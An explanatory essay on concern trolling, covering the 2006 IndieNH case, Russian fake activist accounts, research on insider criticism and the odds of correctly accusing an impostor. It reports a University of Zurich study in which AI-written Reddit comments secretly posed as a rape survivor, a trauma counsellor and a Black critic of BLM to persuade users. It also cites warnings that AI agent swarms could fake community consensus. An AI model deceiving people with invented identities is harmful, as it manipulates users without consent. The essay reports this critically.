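# Concern trolling: feigned sympathy in argument

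## What is concern trolling, and where did the term come from?

Concern trolling is posing as a supporter of a cause to weaken it by voicing worries about it. The term comes from American political blogs of the mid-2000s. People have since stretched it to cover unwelcome advice, criticism from allies and alarm about artificial intelligence, so two people who use the term may be making different accusations.

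Take an invented case. Some residents are campaigning to keep their town library open, and a comment appears on the campaign's web page:

> I've signed every petition and I want the library saved as much as anyone here. I'm just worried that another march will make us look like cranks. Maybe we should sit this one out and wait for the council's report?

Suppose the writer works for a developer who hopes to buy the building. The comment is then concern trolling in the strict sense, which requires that a writer knowingly pretend to share a group's goal, actually oppose it, and voice a worry in order to weaken the group's pursuit of it.

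The same message would not be concern trolling if the facts about the writer were different. A resident who wants the library saved and fears the march will backfire is a sincere critic. If the developer's employee signs with a job title, they no longer claim to share the goal, and the message is advice from an open opponent. Someone who poses as a campaigner only for the fun of starting a quarrel is an ordinary troll.

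An insincere concern can still be sound. The march might really make the campaigners look like cranks, and a clever impostor would pick a worry with some truth in it. So whether the speaker is sincere and whether the concern is sound are separate questions.

"Troll" is older internet slang for someone who posts to provoke or disrupt a discussion. The word recalls both the monster of Scandinavian folklore and the fishing method of trailing a baited line behind a boat. Trolling was already associated with apparent sincerity before anyone wrote about concern trolls. Reagle's *Troll-plex* cites Susan Herring and co-authors' study of a feminist forum, which counted messages as trolling if they looked sincere, aimed at a predictable reaction and wasted the group's time on futile argument. A concern troll wants more than a reaction, usually for the group to drop a plan, a candidate or a way of talking.

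### The first uses

The best evidence for when the term appeared comes from an American Dialect Society mailing list. In April 2012, Horn (2012) asked in *new (to me) lexical item* whether everyone else had known the phrase for longer than he had. Zimmer (2012) replied under the same title that the noun had been in use since at least 2005.

His earliest example is "A Troll Bestiary", posted on the blog Metacomments on 14 January 2005. Its author particularly despised the "Concerned" Troll, putting the adjective in mocking quotation marks, and later in the post shortened the name to "concern" troll. The author wrote that readers would recognize these trolls "without fail" because their concerns took the form of Republican talking points, a test that relied on what commenters said without checking who they were.

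Zimmer's next example comes from Usenet, an older network of discussion groups. On 14 July 2005 a poster there dismissed a man calling himself Rick as a right-winger "doing a concern-troll", and parodied the routine of claiming to have voted for Obama, to be a registered Democrat and to be so concerned about his beloved party. The poster added that such people were "common as dirt" on blogs, so some users already thought of the act as a cliché by then.

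The term spread through 2006. Dictionary.com's *concern troll* notes that it appeared without a definition on Daily Kos, the largest liberal group blog, on 3 March of that year. On 16 December, Ana Marie Cox defined it for readers of Time magazine as a "more subtle beast than your standard troll", someone whose comments seem sympathetic but who wants to sow doubt. Her example was a Republican staffer who had resigned that autumn.

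### IndieNH

The staffer was Tad Furtado, policy director for Charles Bass, a Republican congressman from New Hampshire. Bass was defending his seat against the Democrat Paul Hodes, whom he had beaten comfortably two years earlier.

Mike Caulfield had been running NH-02 Progressive, a small Democratic blog about the district, for about two weeks when a commenter began posting there as IndyNH, and later as IndieNH. Caulfield described what followed in Silicon Valley Watcher's *Bloggers, press expose lying Hill staffer*. After he wrote about a press conference where Bass discussed a stem cell research bill, IndieNH replied that he hated to look as if he were "pimping for Bass", but he wanted "my party" to hit the congressman where it would hurt, and "Stem cells ain't it", because Bass had been a key supporter of the bill. Two days later, Caulfield criticised Bass over the minimum wage. IndieNH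 looked up the record and reported that Bass had just voted to raise it to $7.25, adding, "Looks like our voices had an impact." Caulfield found it odd that someone sophisticated enough to check congressional voting records could be so naive about the politics behind the vote.

In the comments that became famous, IndieNH scoffed at a poll showing Bass and Hodes level and suggested that Democrats spend their time and donations elsewhere. According to Raw Story's *GOP Aide Busted For Fake Blog Posts On Liberal Sites* (2006), a reprint of an item in the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call, he said he was going through the list of competitive races to decide where to send his next contribution. "Maybe CT or NY for me," he wrote, and asked whether other New Hampshire Democrats would like to pool their efforts and perhaps go down by bus in November.

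Caulfield checked the commenter's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It led to New Jersey the first time and to "housegate-10", a server that carries much of the House of Representatives' web traffic, the second. Laura Clawson, who ran another local blog, Blue Granite, was also getting visits from the House, and the bloggers could see some of the visitor's searches, including "Hodes and gay marriage" and "Hodes and taxes". None of this identified the commenter by name, but the bloggers reasoned that very few House offices, and probably only one, would care about a single race in New Hampshire.

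Caulfield and Clawson published what they had, and the story moved to the front page of Daily Kos. Someone connected to the Hodes campaign called Roll Call, which called Bass's office, and the office admitted it. Roll Call ran the item on Monday 25 September 2006. Furtado resigned the next day, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *House Aide Resigns Over Fake Blog Posts*. Bass said he had known nothing about the posts and referred the matter to the House ethics committee, as The New York Sun's *Rep. Bass's Aide Resigns After Deceptive Blog Posts* reported. He later hired Furtado again for a job at the Main Street Partnership, which baffled the New Hampshire business paper NHBR.

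Hodes won the election on 7 November by 108,743 votes to 94,088, or about 53 per cent to 46. The scandal probably does not explain the result. Fox News' *Hodes Defeats Six-Term Incumbent Bass to Win New Hampshire House Seat* (2006) attributed it to national discontent with Republicans, which Hodes had tied to Bass. There is also no sign that IndieNH's comments hurt Hodes much while they lasted, since the bloggers themselves conceded, in remarks that NHBR picked up, that they did not have "heavy numbers of readers". Caulfield guessed that Furtado was trying to reach reporters. Local blogs ranked high in Google searches, so a reporter looking into Bass might land on one and find that even a keen Hodes supporter had doubts about the story.

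The case is still the standard example because it is well documented. The comments survive, the server log contradicts the claim to be a Hodes supporter, and the congressman's office confessed. Only the purpose has to be inferred, since the office said only that there was "no good reason" for the posts, though it is hard to think of an innocent motive for telling an opponent's donors to send their money to Connecticut. The advice to abandon the race was bad, as the result showed, but the remark that stem cells were a poor line of attack against a Republican who had backed the research may well have been right.

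Furtado was also running a sock puppet, a false online identity used to hide who is posting, and a local blogger writing on Daily Kos that October accused him of both sock puppetry and concern trolling. The two don't always go together, since a sock puppet can support its owner and a concern troll can post under a real name. A devil's advocate, unlike a concern troll, argues against a position to test it and will admit to doing so. Complaints about a group's tone may come from concern trolls, but loyal members make them too.

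### How the meaning widened

People disagreed almost from the start about how strictly to define "concern troll". On 22 September 2006, three days before the Roll Call item, a contributor to Daily Kos wrote that a concern troll "doesn't necessarily pose as a Democrat", and held a contest to name the kind of troll who did. The same contributor worried that efforts to drive out these impostors were catching too many earnest Democrats.

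Brendan Nyhan, then a graduate student and a critic of political spin in both parties, had never heard the phrase "concern troll" until commenters called him one after he quarreled with liberal bloggers. *Making up a new Brendan* (Nyhan, 2006) quotes another blogger's account that the term first referred to people who "pretend at being progressive Democrats" while suggesting the most damaging thing they could, but had come to mean centrist Democrats and "anyone who calls for civility in a blog". A centrist Democrat who asks for civility usually does want Democrats to win, so the later use still implies professed concern but no longer implies hidden opposition or intent to harm. Nyhan compared it to the way some conservatives used "political correctness" to avoid answering criticism.

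The term was next applied to newspaper writers. In December 2007 the economist Brad DeLong denounced a Washington Post article by Perry Bacon as a "concern-troll hit piece". Bacon had written about the false rumours that Barack Obama was a Muslim, and DeLong thought the article had mainly helped to spread them. Nyhan objected to the term, and DeLong replied in a comment that Nyhan reprinted in *More on the jargon of "concern troll"*. DeLong argued that Bacon had adopted the viewpoint of someone watching Obama deal with the rumours, which matched neither Bacon's real intentions nor the article's main effects. Nyhan replied that DeLong had no idea what Bacon's intentions were.

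Nyhan had the stronger argument. A concern troll claims to share a group's goal, but Bacon wrote under his own name and never claimed to support Obama. DeLong treated the reporter's pose of neutrality as a substitute for that claim, then inferred Bacon's purpose from the article's effect. But an article can do unintended harm, and DeLong offered nothing to rule that out.

Others extended the term beyond fake accounts. James Wolcott of Vanity Fair applied it to a conservative columnist at the New York Daily News. In The Hill, Markos Moulitsas, the founder of Daily Kos, applied it to Republicans who offered the Democrats public advice. These Republicans may have feigned goodwill, but they did not pretend to be Democrats, so readers could discount their advice accordingly.

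By 2012, linguists on the mailing list had collected several different uses of the term. Horn passed on a student's example, the television journalist Geraldo Rivera, who had responded to the shooting of Trayvon Martin by urging young people of colour not to wear hooded sweatshirts. Nathan (2012), in *New to me, too*, found commenters at the libertarian magazine Reason applying the term to reporters and lawmakers who worried about the overprescription of painkillers. Steinbok (2012), in *new (to me) lexical item*, described a variant with no hidden opposition, for people who really are on the same side but constantly find flaws in it. In the same message he objected to a list member who had said it was not "constructive" for "our group" to discuss so recent a term, and had advised sticking to the nineteenth century or earlier. The list member's comment looks very much like a joking imitation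 of a concern troll, but Steinbok answered it seriously.

The term also stopped requiring deliberate pretence. The Geek Feminism Wiki, a reference site about women in technology and related communities, defines a concern troll as a critic "posing as an actual or potential ally" who has a few concerns to settle first. This is close to the strict sense, but the wiki adds that concern trolls "are not always self-aware" and may believe they are allies even though they have never liked a feminist opinion they encountered. Someone who believes their own profession of support is not posing or using concerns as a cover for sabotage, so in this broader sense the term can describe anyone who never stops objecting.

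Two of the wiki's examples show how broad the definition has become. One man took part in discussions of gender in open-source software while writing elsewhere that women were lazy and bad at programming, which showed that his concern was feigned. Another wrote that women and men should have the same opportunities, that the technology world had some way to go, and that keeping meticulous track of past problems might make it harder to move forward. Everything the wiki quotes from the second man is consistent with sincerity, and its contributors concede that honest critics may be labeled concern trolls.

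Many people now first meet the term outside politics. Bustle's *What Is Concern Trolling* dates its wide popularity to late 2013 and early 2014, and much of its everyday use is in arguments about bodies and health. Dictionary.com describes concern trolls outside politics as people who press otherwise healthy fat people to diet, claiming to worry about their health when the real motive is dislike of fat people. These trolls still feign concern, but the goal they pretend to share is one person's well-being, and they aren't trying to sabotage a movement.

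The Swaddle's *What Is Concern Trolling* defines the practice more broadly, as disrupting conversation with "unwanted/irrelevant advice" about someone's problems or life choices, whether the adviser acts from spite or unconsciously. Its main example is the actress Jameela Jamil, who had attacked the Kardashian family for years before she began criticising the weight-loss products they promoted. The writer, Aditi Murti, allows that Jamil might be a feminist who is still learning, but argues that the damage is the same either way. This broad sense requires none of the three conditions and covers any professed concern that the hearer finds unhelpful or suspect, whether or not the speaker is pretending.

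## Why pose as a friend instead of arguing as an opponent?

Posing as a friend is a way to stop people from taking a worry less seriously because of who raised it. In the library example, campaigners would have given the same worry much less weight if the developer's employee had signed with a job title.

### What the pose buys

Posing as a friend gets the writer a hearing. Campaigners have little reason to consult opponents about tactics and may keep them out of the discussion, but someone who claims to have signed every petition can join in.

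Posing as a friend leads readers to assume that the writer means well, which makes the comment stronger evidence to them. A developer would call the march a mistake whether or not it was one, so the developer's opinion is no evidence either way. A supporter who wants the march to work would normally call it a mistake only if they believed it. Suppose a campaigner thinks the march has a 30 per cent chance of backfiring, and that real supporters are four times as likely to voice this worry when it is true as when it is false. The campaigner should raise the estimate to about 63 per cent after hearing the worry from a supporter, but leave it at 30 after hearing it from the developer. The numbers are invented, but they show how an impostor can mislead a campaigner who reasons correctly and is wrong only about who is speaking.

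The pose also makes the comment awkward to rebut. Members can tell an open opponent to go away, but if they say the same to an apparent member, they look intolerant of disagreement and may offend others who privately share the doubt. Anyone who suspects a trick has to answer the worry on its merits or make an accusation that is usually hard to prove.

The most direct harm is that people stop trying. IndieNH, the congressional aide posing as a Democrat, told Democrats to spend their money in other states. A march is especially easy to damage this way because whether it is worth attending depends on how many others turn up. A comment may convince readers that everyone else is wavering, even if they still think the march is a good idea.

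A false friend can also divide a group, as some members take the worry seriously, others call it sabotage, and they keep arguing after the comment has passed. Exposing the impostor may make this worse if members start looking for others. The Daily Kos contributor feared this in 2006, when sincere Democrats were getting caught up in the search.

It's less clear that posing as a friend makes members spend more time replying. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre gave 118 University of Wyoming students a comment complaining that students there lacked culture and diversity. Half thought a fellow student had written it, and half thought the writer was a student at a rival university in Colorado. Everyone had five minutes to divide between writing a reply and solving anagrams. Students spent an average of 129 seconds answering the outsider and 90 answering the insider,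 and those answering the outsider solved fewer anagrams. The gap in writing time was smaller when the other task was watching a funny cartoon, and no longer statistically significant when anagrams earned tickets for a prize draw. Still, someone who only wants to waste a group's time might do better as an open opponent. However, the experiment allowed only one comment and one reply, while a patient impostor can keep raising concerns for weeks.

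### How much better do insiders fare?

Psychologists have studied the presumption of good motives through the intergroup sensitivity effect, people's tendency to take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) had Australians read a script in which an Australian or a foreigner made either positive or negative remarks about Australia. Readers tolerated the Australian critic surprisingly well and reacted defensively to the foreign one, but the speaker's nationality made no such difference to how they received praise. The pattern also held when the group was university students, and a further experiment traced it to the belief that insiders' criticism was more legitimate and constructive.

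Another possible explanation is that insiders know more about their group. Hornsey and Imani (2004) tested this in three experiments in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*. In the version described in the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), Australians read an interview in which the speaker called them uncultured, intolerant of Asians and racist towards Aborigines. Only 5 per cent strongly disagreed when the speaker was Australian, compared with half when the speaker was English. Readers were as defensive towards foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for years as towards foreigners who had never been there. Readers' judgements of whether the critic meant to be constructive statistically accounted for the effect, but their judgements of the critic's experience did not. However, Australian critics who seemed to lack experience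 lost some of their advantage.

Claiming to belong should work better for an impostor than claiming to be an expert. An honest outsider has a harder time persuading people, and better arguments may not help. In *Shooting the messenger*, Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) found that people rejected outside critics regardless of the quality of their arguments.

*Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2021) reports that most of the classic experiments had too few participants to measure the effect reliably, and that they relied on ratings that required no sacrifice from participants. The effect still appears in later work that deals with both problems, although it looks modest.

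The best test is a large replication, *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* (Thürmer, McCrea and Beck, 2025). Reviewers approved the plan before the team collected any data. The 2,207 participants, from Canada, China and Japan, each read four comments describing people from some country as difficult to work with. The researchers assigned the commenters' nationalities at random, so the same words came sometimes from a compatriot of the people criticised and sometimes from a foreigner. Participants then rated each comment and decided how many tickets for a cash draw its writer deserved. Participants who withheld tickets also lost some of their own.

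Participants rated a comment aimed at their own country as more constructive when it came from an insider rather than an outsider (effect size *d* = 0.32). Effect size here is the difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The effects on anger and on tickets were about 0.2, though in Canada the effect on anger was only 0.09.

Participants also preferred insiders when the comment was about a country that wasn't theirs. The effect on constructiveness across the whole sample was 0.39, slightly larger than when the comment was about their own country, though most of these bystander effects disappeared among Chinese participants. So an impostor may gain something with onlookers as well as with the group. This fits Caulfield's guess that IndieNH was really writing for reporters.

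None of those measures covers whether readers agreed with the critic. Adelman and Verkuyten (2019) tested this in *Rules of engagement*. They told 808 Dutch people about a man in Gouda, with either a typical Dutch name or a Middle Eastern one, who had put up a poster reading either "The Dutch are the problem" or "Refugees are the problem". On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.48 when the man seemed to be blaming his own group and 2.94 when he seemed to be blaming the other, an effect size of 0.36. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so the typical reader still disagreed with the insider, but less firmly than with the outsider.

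### Where the advantage runs out

Belonging to a group only partly protects a critic. *When group members dissent* (Reiman and Killoran, 2022) reports two experiments, each with more than 600 Americans, about a man who criticised or insulted the Democratic or Republican party. Participants disliked attacks on their own party less when the man belonged to it. But they judged him more harshly than a member of the rival party who attacked that party, which psychologists call the black sheep effect.

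The insider also has to look committed. *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016) reviews studies in which the insider's advantage disappeared when the critic was a newcomer or seemed weakly attached to the group, and others in which insiders fared worse if they criticised the group in public. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) found that the advantage also disappeared when people felt their group was under threat.

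That works against most concern trolls, who tend to be new accounts posting in public, often during an election or some other fight, when members are most likely to feel threatened. It may explain why so many of them begin by professing their loyalty at length.

Some critics who openly say they are outsiders can get much of the hearing that insiders get. Tan cites experiments in which outside critics met less defensiveness when they used "we" to include both groups, or admitted that their own group had the same fault. In a 2026 study by Thürmer, McLeod and McCrea, American participants accepted a critical call for climate action as readily from a European, who shared their Western identity, as from another American, but rejected it from a Chinese participant.

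It is unclear how far these findings apply to impostors, because the critics in the experiments weren't impostors within the story that participants read. The 2025 replication did show that a false label works if readers believe it, since the nationalities in it were made up. But those participants got the label from a research team, while readers of a blog have only the commenter's word for it and may doubt it. The comments in the studies were also complaints about a group's character, whereas a concern troll usually recommends an action or, more often, advises against one, and participants had no such action to consider.

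### Black activists from St Petersburg

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg, ran thousands of fake American accounts around the 2016 presidential election. The US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in its 2019 report on Russia's use of social media that the agency targeted African Americans more than any other group. One of its Facebook pages, Blacktivist, drew 11.2 million engagements, such as likes, shares and comments.

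Much of what these accounts posted was ordinary activist material about police violence and Black pride, which built an audience. They also gave advice about voting. In a 2018 indictment, American prosecutors quoted an October 2016 Instagram post by an account called Woke Blacks, which argued against settling for the lesser of two devils and concluded that "we'd surely be better off without voting AT ALL". Blacktivist recommended a vote for Jill Stein, the Green candidate, and promised it would not be wasted.

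This is concern trolling in the strict sense, on a far larger scale than Furtado's. The accounts claimed to want Black Americans to gain power while urging them to give some up. The worry was not absurd, since many real activists doubted that Hillary Clinton deserved their votes.

*Black Trolls Matter* (Freelon, Bossetta, Wells and colleagues, 2020) analysed 5.2 million of the agency's tweets and found that presenting as a Black activist predicted engagement better than anything else it examined. But people can share a post about police violence and still vote. Black turnout fell by about seven percentage points between 2012 and 2016, but Barack Obama had also left the ballot, several states had tightened their voting rules, and no study has isolated the effect of the posts.

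In the closest attempt to measure an effect on voters, Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from roughly 1,500 American Twitter users to the agency's posts in their feeds. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. However, 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most posts. The result is therefore weak evidence about the Black voters on Facebook and Instagram for whom the abstention posts were meant.

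### Invented identities on r/changemyview

The other case comes closer to measuring persuasion. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view. In April 2025 the forum's moderators disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for about four months. The researchers posted more than 1,700 of these comments.

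In many of the comments, the AI accounts claimed a personal history. They posed as a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and, in the example closest to concern trolling, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Like concern trolls, they used a false identity to gain standing in the argument, but the researchers had a different purpose, since the system argued against whatever the poster believed.

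In a draft summary of their results, the researchers compared three versions of the system. Comments that used only the text of the post earned deltas about 17 per cent of the time. When a second model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts, the rate was about 18 per cent. The rate was 9 per cent for a version trained on the forum's past winning comments. The human baseline was about 3 per cent.

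Those differences are large, but they don't show that the false identities caused them. The researchers never compared the same argument with and without an invented biography, so the gain may have come from fluent, well-organised prose. Posters on this forum have also asked to have their minds changed, and a delta records only what they say in public that day. The researchers dropped their plan to publish, so the summary never became a full paper that others could check.

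Most objections were about ethics. The forum's users had not consented, though the researchers told the model that they had given informed consent. The forum's rules also required people to disclose AI-written comments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. The moderators were especially angry about the invented trauma, because real survivors use the forum and had been replying to an AI.

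The experiment did show that a small team could keep such personas going for months without the forum's users exposing them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026) argue that groups of AI agents with lasting identities could join communities, learn how their members talk and fake a consensus among them. This would get around the newcomer problem, since a program can keep being agreeable for a year. They warn about what could happen and don't measure an effect.

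There is good evidence that people pose as friends and that readers treat someone they believe is an insider somewhat more kindly, but only weak evidence that an impostor's concerns change what a group decides or does. A convincing test would give real campaigners the same advice to stand down, signed at random by a self-described supporter or an open opponent, and then compare how many in each group turned up.

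## Can it be told from sincere criticism?

Readers can rarely tell concern trolling from sincere criticism by the comments alone. In the library example, the developer's employee and an anxious resident could post the same words. People who think they have spotted a concern troll usually rely on how the critic behaves over several exchanges, which is weak evidence, or on facts from outside the conversation, which can be very strong evidence.

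### The proposed signs

The Geek Feminism Wiki lists signs of concern trolling, chiefly that concern trolls retreat from answers to their questions instead of engaging with them. Suppose the campaigners reply to the worried commenter with examples of marches that saved other libraries, and the commenter never comes back. An impostor might leave because the answer was good, but a sincere resident might also leave, either because six replies at once felt like an ambush or because the answer had persuaded them and they saw no need to say so. Newcomers are especially likely to leave like this because they have few ties to the group.

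According to the wiki, people who keep asking a question without absorbing earlier answers are also suspect. But when a group sees the same question fifty times, it may have come from fifty newcomers who each asked it once. A long-standing member who dissents may also repeat a question because they thought the answer was poor, even though the members who accept that answer regard the matter as settled.

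The best sign is probably that a supposed ally has never agreed with the group on anything, because people who share a goal should agree about something. However, many people comment only when they disagree, so a member who silently approves of nine posts and objects to the tenth leaves a record containing only objections. Someone can also want the library saved and think that the petition, the march and the slogan are all mistakes.

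The wiki's other signs include calling an argument too extreme and insisting that another problem matters more, but loyal members often do both.

A careful impostor can avoid most of these signs. IndieNH, for example, kept up the conversation and cheered an apparent Democratic success. Anyone who has read the list knows to concede a point now and then, so people who rely on it may flag more stubborn members than skilled impostors. They would at least not flag an open opponent who answers every objection.

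### Evidence from outside the conversation

The strongest evidence of concern trolling is evidence that contradicts what critics have claimed about themselves. The server trace in the Furtado case did this, and so did the remarks about lazy women programmers that one of the wiki's supposed allies had made elsewhere. If the developer's employee had told a colleague, "I've said the march will make them look like cranks, so with luck they'll stay at home", that one message would show both that the employee opposed the marchers and that the warning was meant to keep them at home.

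Financial ties are harder to interpret. A salary from the developer gives someone a reason to pretend, but an employee of the developer may also use the library and have sincere concerns about it. A payment for posting the comments would be much stronger evidence of pretence. Past statements of opposition are also some evidence, though people change their minds. An AI-written persona may have no employer, colleagues or past to check.

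Without such evidence, a concern troll can deny the charge. Terzian and Corbalán (2024), in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force*, help explain why the denial works. They discuss people who abuse the phrase "let me play devil's advocate". In one of their cases, a radio host invited tattooed women to phone in about street harassment, and the first caller was a man who wanted to debate whether it was really a problem. The phrase makes the speaker appear to be testing an idea rather than asserting it, so listeners can't hold him to it.

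Terzian and Corbalán argue that a denial is stronger when an innocent act looks just like the offence. A troll who says "I was only trolling" admits the offence, but a devil's advocate can claim to have been helping everyone, and anyone who complains seems to have missed the point.

They mention concern trolling only in passing, but their argument fits it well. Concern trolling resembles loyal criticism, which most groups say they welcome, so a troll can use "I'm only saying this because I want us to win" both to pose as an ally and to answer accusations of bad faith. A devil's advocate doesn't claim to believe the argument, so nobody can refute them by discovering what they really think. Concern trolls are more exposed in this respect because they claim to share the group's goal, and that claim can turn out to be false.

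### How often would a suspicion be right?

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of critics who are pretending. Nobody has measured it for concern trolling. Suppose 5 of every 100 critics are pretending.

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without training or aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Suppose a campaigner judges the 100 critics with 54 per cent accuracy for pretenders and sincere critics alike. On average, the campaigner will flag 2.7 of the 5 pretenders and 43.7 of the 95 sincere critics. About 6 per cent of the flagged critics will therefore be pretenders, barely more than the 5 per cent among all the critics. People in the studies actually caught 47 per cent of lies and believed 61 per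 cent of truths, and those rates also give about 6 per cent.

A much better test, perhaps a refined list of signs, might catch 80 per cent of pretenders and wrongly flag 20 per cent of sincere critics. In a group of 5 pretenders and 95 sincere critics, it would flag 4 pretenders and 19 sincere critics, so an accusation based on it would be right 17 per cent of the time. A trace such as a server log might catch only 60 per cent of pretenders but wrongly flag just 0.1 per cent of sincere critics. It would flag, on average, 3 pretenders and about 0.1 sincere critics, so an accusation would be right 97 per cent of the time.

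What matters is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is pretending by that ratio, which is about 1.2 for ordinary judgement, 4 for the better test and 600 for the trace. The accuracy figures for the better test and the trace are invented, like the base rate, but the pattern holds when the base rate changes:

| Share of critics who are pretending | Flagged by ordinary judgement | Flagged by the better test | Flagged by a trace |
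|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 86% |
| 5% | 6% | 17% | 97% |
| 20% | 23% | 50% | 99% |
| 50% | 54% | 80% | over 99% |

*Each entry is the chance that a flagged critic is really pretending.*

In a group that an organised influence campaign is known to have targeted, the base rate may be high enough for behaviour to be useful evidence. Combining signs can also help, since two independent signs, each as good as the better test, would raise the chance of pretence from 17 per cent to 46. But the proposed signs aren't independent, because a stubborn sincere critic is likely to show several at once. Failing to find a trace doesn't clear anyone either, as it only lowers the chance of pretence from 5 per cent to about 2.

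Laboratory studies of lie detection are only a rough guide to judging blog comments. According to Bond and DePaulo, most of the judges saw and heard strangers, and nearly 90 per cent of the samples judged equal numbers of lies and truths. A moderator who has known a commenter for years may do better, although even the best sample in the review averaged only 73 per cent accuracy. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent, so they may wrongly judge a nervous newcomer to be insincere.

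In a closer test, *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy* (Lees, Banas and colleagues, 2023) showed 2,847 Americans eight Twitter accounts, four genuine and four run by the Russian, Iranian or Venezuelan state. People who had first taken a quiz on spotting fakes judged an average of 4.25 accounts correctly, compared with 3.82 for people who had played an unrelated game. The quiz mostly made people more suspicious. It raised the number of trolls they caught from 1.97 to 2.62 out of four, but lowered the number of real people they recognised from 1.85 to 1.61. If 5 per cent of accounts were trolls, accusations from either group would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

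### Suspicion of opponents

The calculation treats mistakes as random, but people may also tend to think the worst of the other side. Waytz, Young and Ginges reported in 2014 that Israelis and Palestinians, and American Democrats and Republicans, tended to see their own side in a conflict as motivated by love of its own group and the other side as motivated by hatred. If people described their own motives accurately, both sides were misjudging each other.

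Hughes and Stewart (2025) noted in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* that nobody had replicated the finding. They studied how it related to perceived threat among American partisans. Those who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but their view of their own party's motives didn't vary with threat. The link is a correlation, so harsh views may cause the sense of threat.

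Suspicion is sometimes justified. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, ran experiments with football fans and supporters of political parties, and found that a wish to harm the other side can be a real motive when enmity is strong. All this research is about hostility, however, and a hostile critic may be open about it. It is relevant to concern trolling because a group under attack is probably too quick to see enemies among its critics.

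### Can software measure bad faith?

*In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to label bad faith on a large scale. The researchers collected replies to 601 Twitter/X posts from 2024 by major American news organisations and government agencies, each with at least 100 comments. Two people independently labelled a random sample of 400 replies as good or bad faith, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 87.7 per cent of the replies, with a kappa of 0.64 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). ChatGPT-4, given a list of criteria, matched the final human labels 89 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.75.

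By the human labels, 68.3 per cent of the replies were in bad faith. ChatGPT then labelled all 31,283 unique replies and put the figure at about 75 per cent, with 81.3 per cent for verified accounts and 71.5 for unverified ones. (The abstract gives 91.7 per cent for verified accounts, which doesn't match the results.)

These numbers measure conduct. The criteria for bad faith include sarcasm, personal attacks, changing the subject and unsupported generalisation, all of which people can do sincerely. One example of bad faith is a reply to NASA mocking two astronauts as "So so old", and there is no reason to doubt that its writer meant it. The paper's definition mentions "genuine questions" and "deliberate misrepresentation", but the instructions to ChatGPT omit these references to intention and cover only constructive inquiry and misrepresentation.

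A good concern troll would meet the criteria for good faith, which include a respectful tone, relevance and constructive criticism. The comment about the library march meets all of them. Chen and colleagues have a workable measure of unpleasant or unhelpful replies, which a platform might well want, but it can't identify polite concern trolls. A program that looked for deception directly might not either. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that several advanced language models of that year judged true statements well but deceptive ones poorly.

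### Should anyone use the label?

Users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, argued about this in 2014 after one of them came across the wiki's definition. That user thought "concern troll" meant little more than someone slightly to the speaker's right, and doubted that many people pretended to agree. Others replied that impostors exist, but that the wiki's broad definition made it possible to dismiss anyone.

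The defenders of the label argued that forum members have limited time to answer critics. One asked the others to imagine a stream of newcomers who claimed to love rationality and then asked the forum to be fairer to religion. Regulars would get tired of answering them and want a name for the behavior. Another pointed out that some feminist forums exist to get things done, and their members never agreed to debate feminism with everyone who shows up.

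Saving time is a good reason to close a discussion, but it doesn't justify calling anyone a liar. Replying "We've been over this, and here is the thread" saves as much time as calling the newcomer a concern troll, and the reply is true whether or not the newcomer is sincere.

A later exchange on the forum was about tone. In 2019 Benjamin Hoffman, a former employee of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote that either large foundations were "hoarding" money that could have saved millions of lives or published claims about how little it costs to save a life were wildly exaggerated. Zack Davis, another regular, suggested gentler wording, including "accumulating" for "hoarding". Hoffman replied that this removed part of his accusation. He feared that repeated advice of this kind, which he went on to call concern trolling, would gradually make him less clear. A moderator agreed that the two versions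 meant different things and defended Hoffman's right to publish the harsher one, but asked for examples of concern trolling on the site.

Hoffman was right about the wording, since hoarding implies keeping money for its own sake. But nobody suggested that Davis was secretly working for the foundations, so this was concern trolling only in the broad sense. Hoffman could make his whole complaint by saying which claim the edit had deleted.

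Hoffman had already tried to separate such criticism from mind-reading. Nate Soares, another writer in the same circles, had argued that presuming good intentions is a public good and that attacks on people's motives use it up. Hoffman's reply, *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017), proposed judging people's public pattern of behavior instead. A company that tests advertisements until it finds the one that sells best may mislead customers without anyone having decided to lie, and outsiders can point out the distortion without knowing what anyone felt. That seems right, but calling the pattern "bad intent" brings back the accusation he wanted to avoid. One commenter added that charges of bad faith are tempting because people can make them with little evidence.

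### When the motive matters

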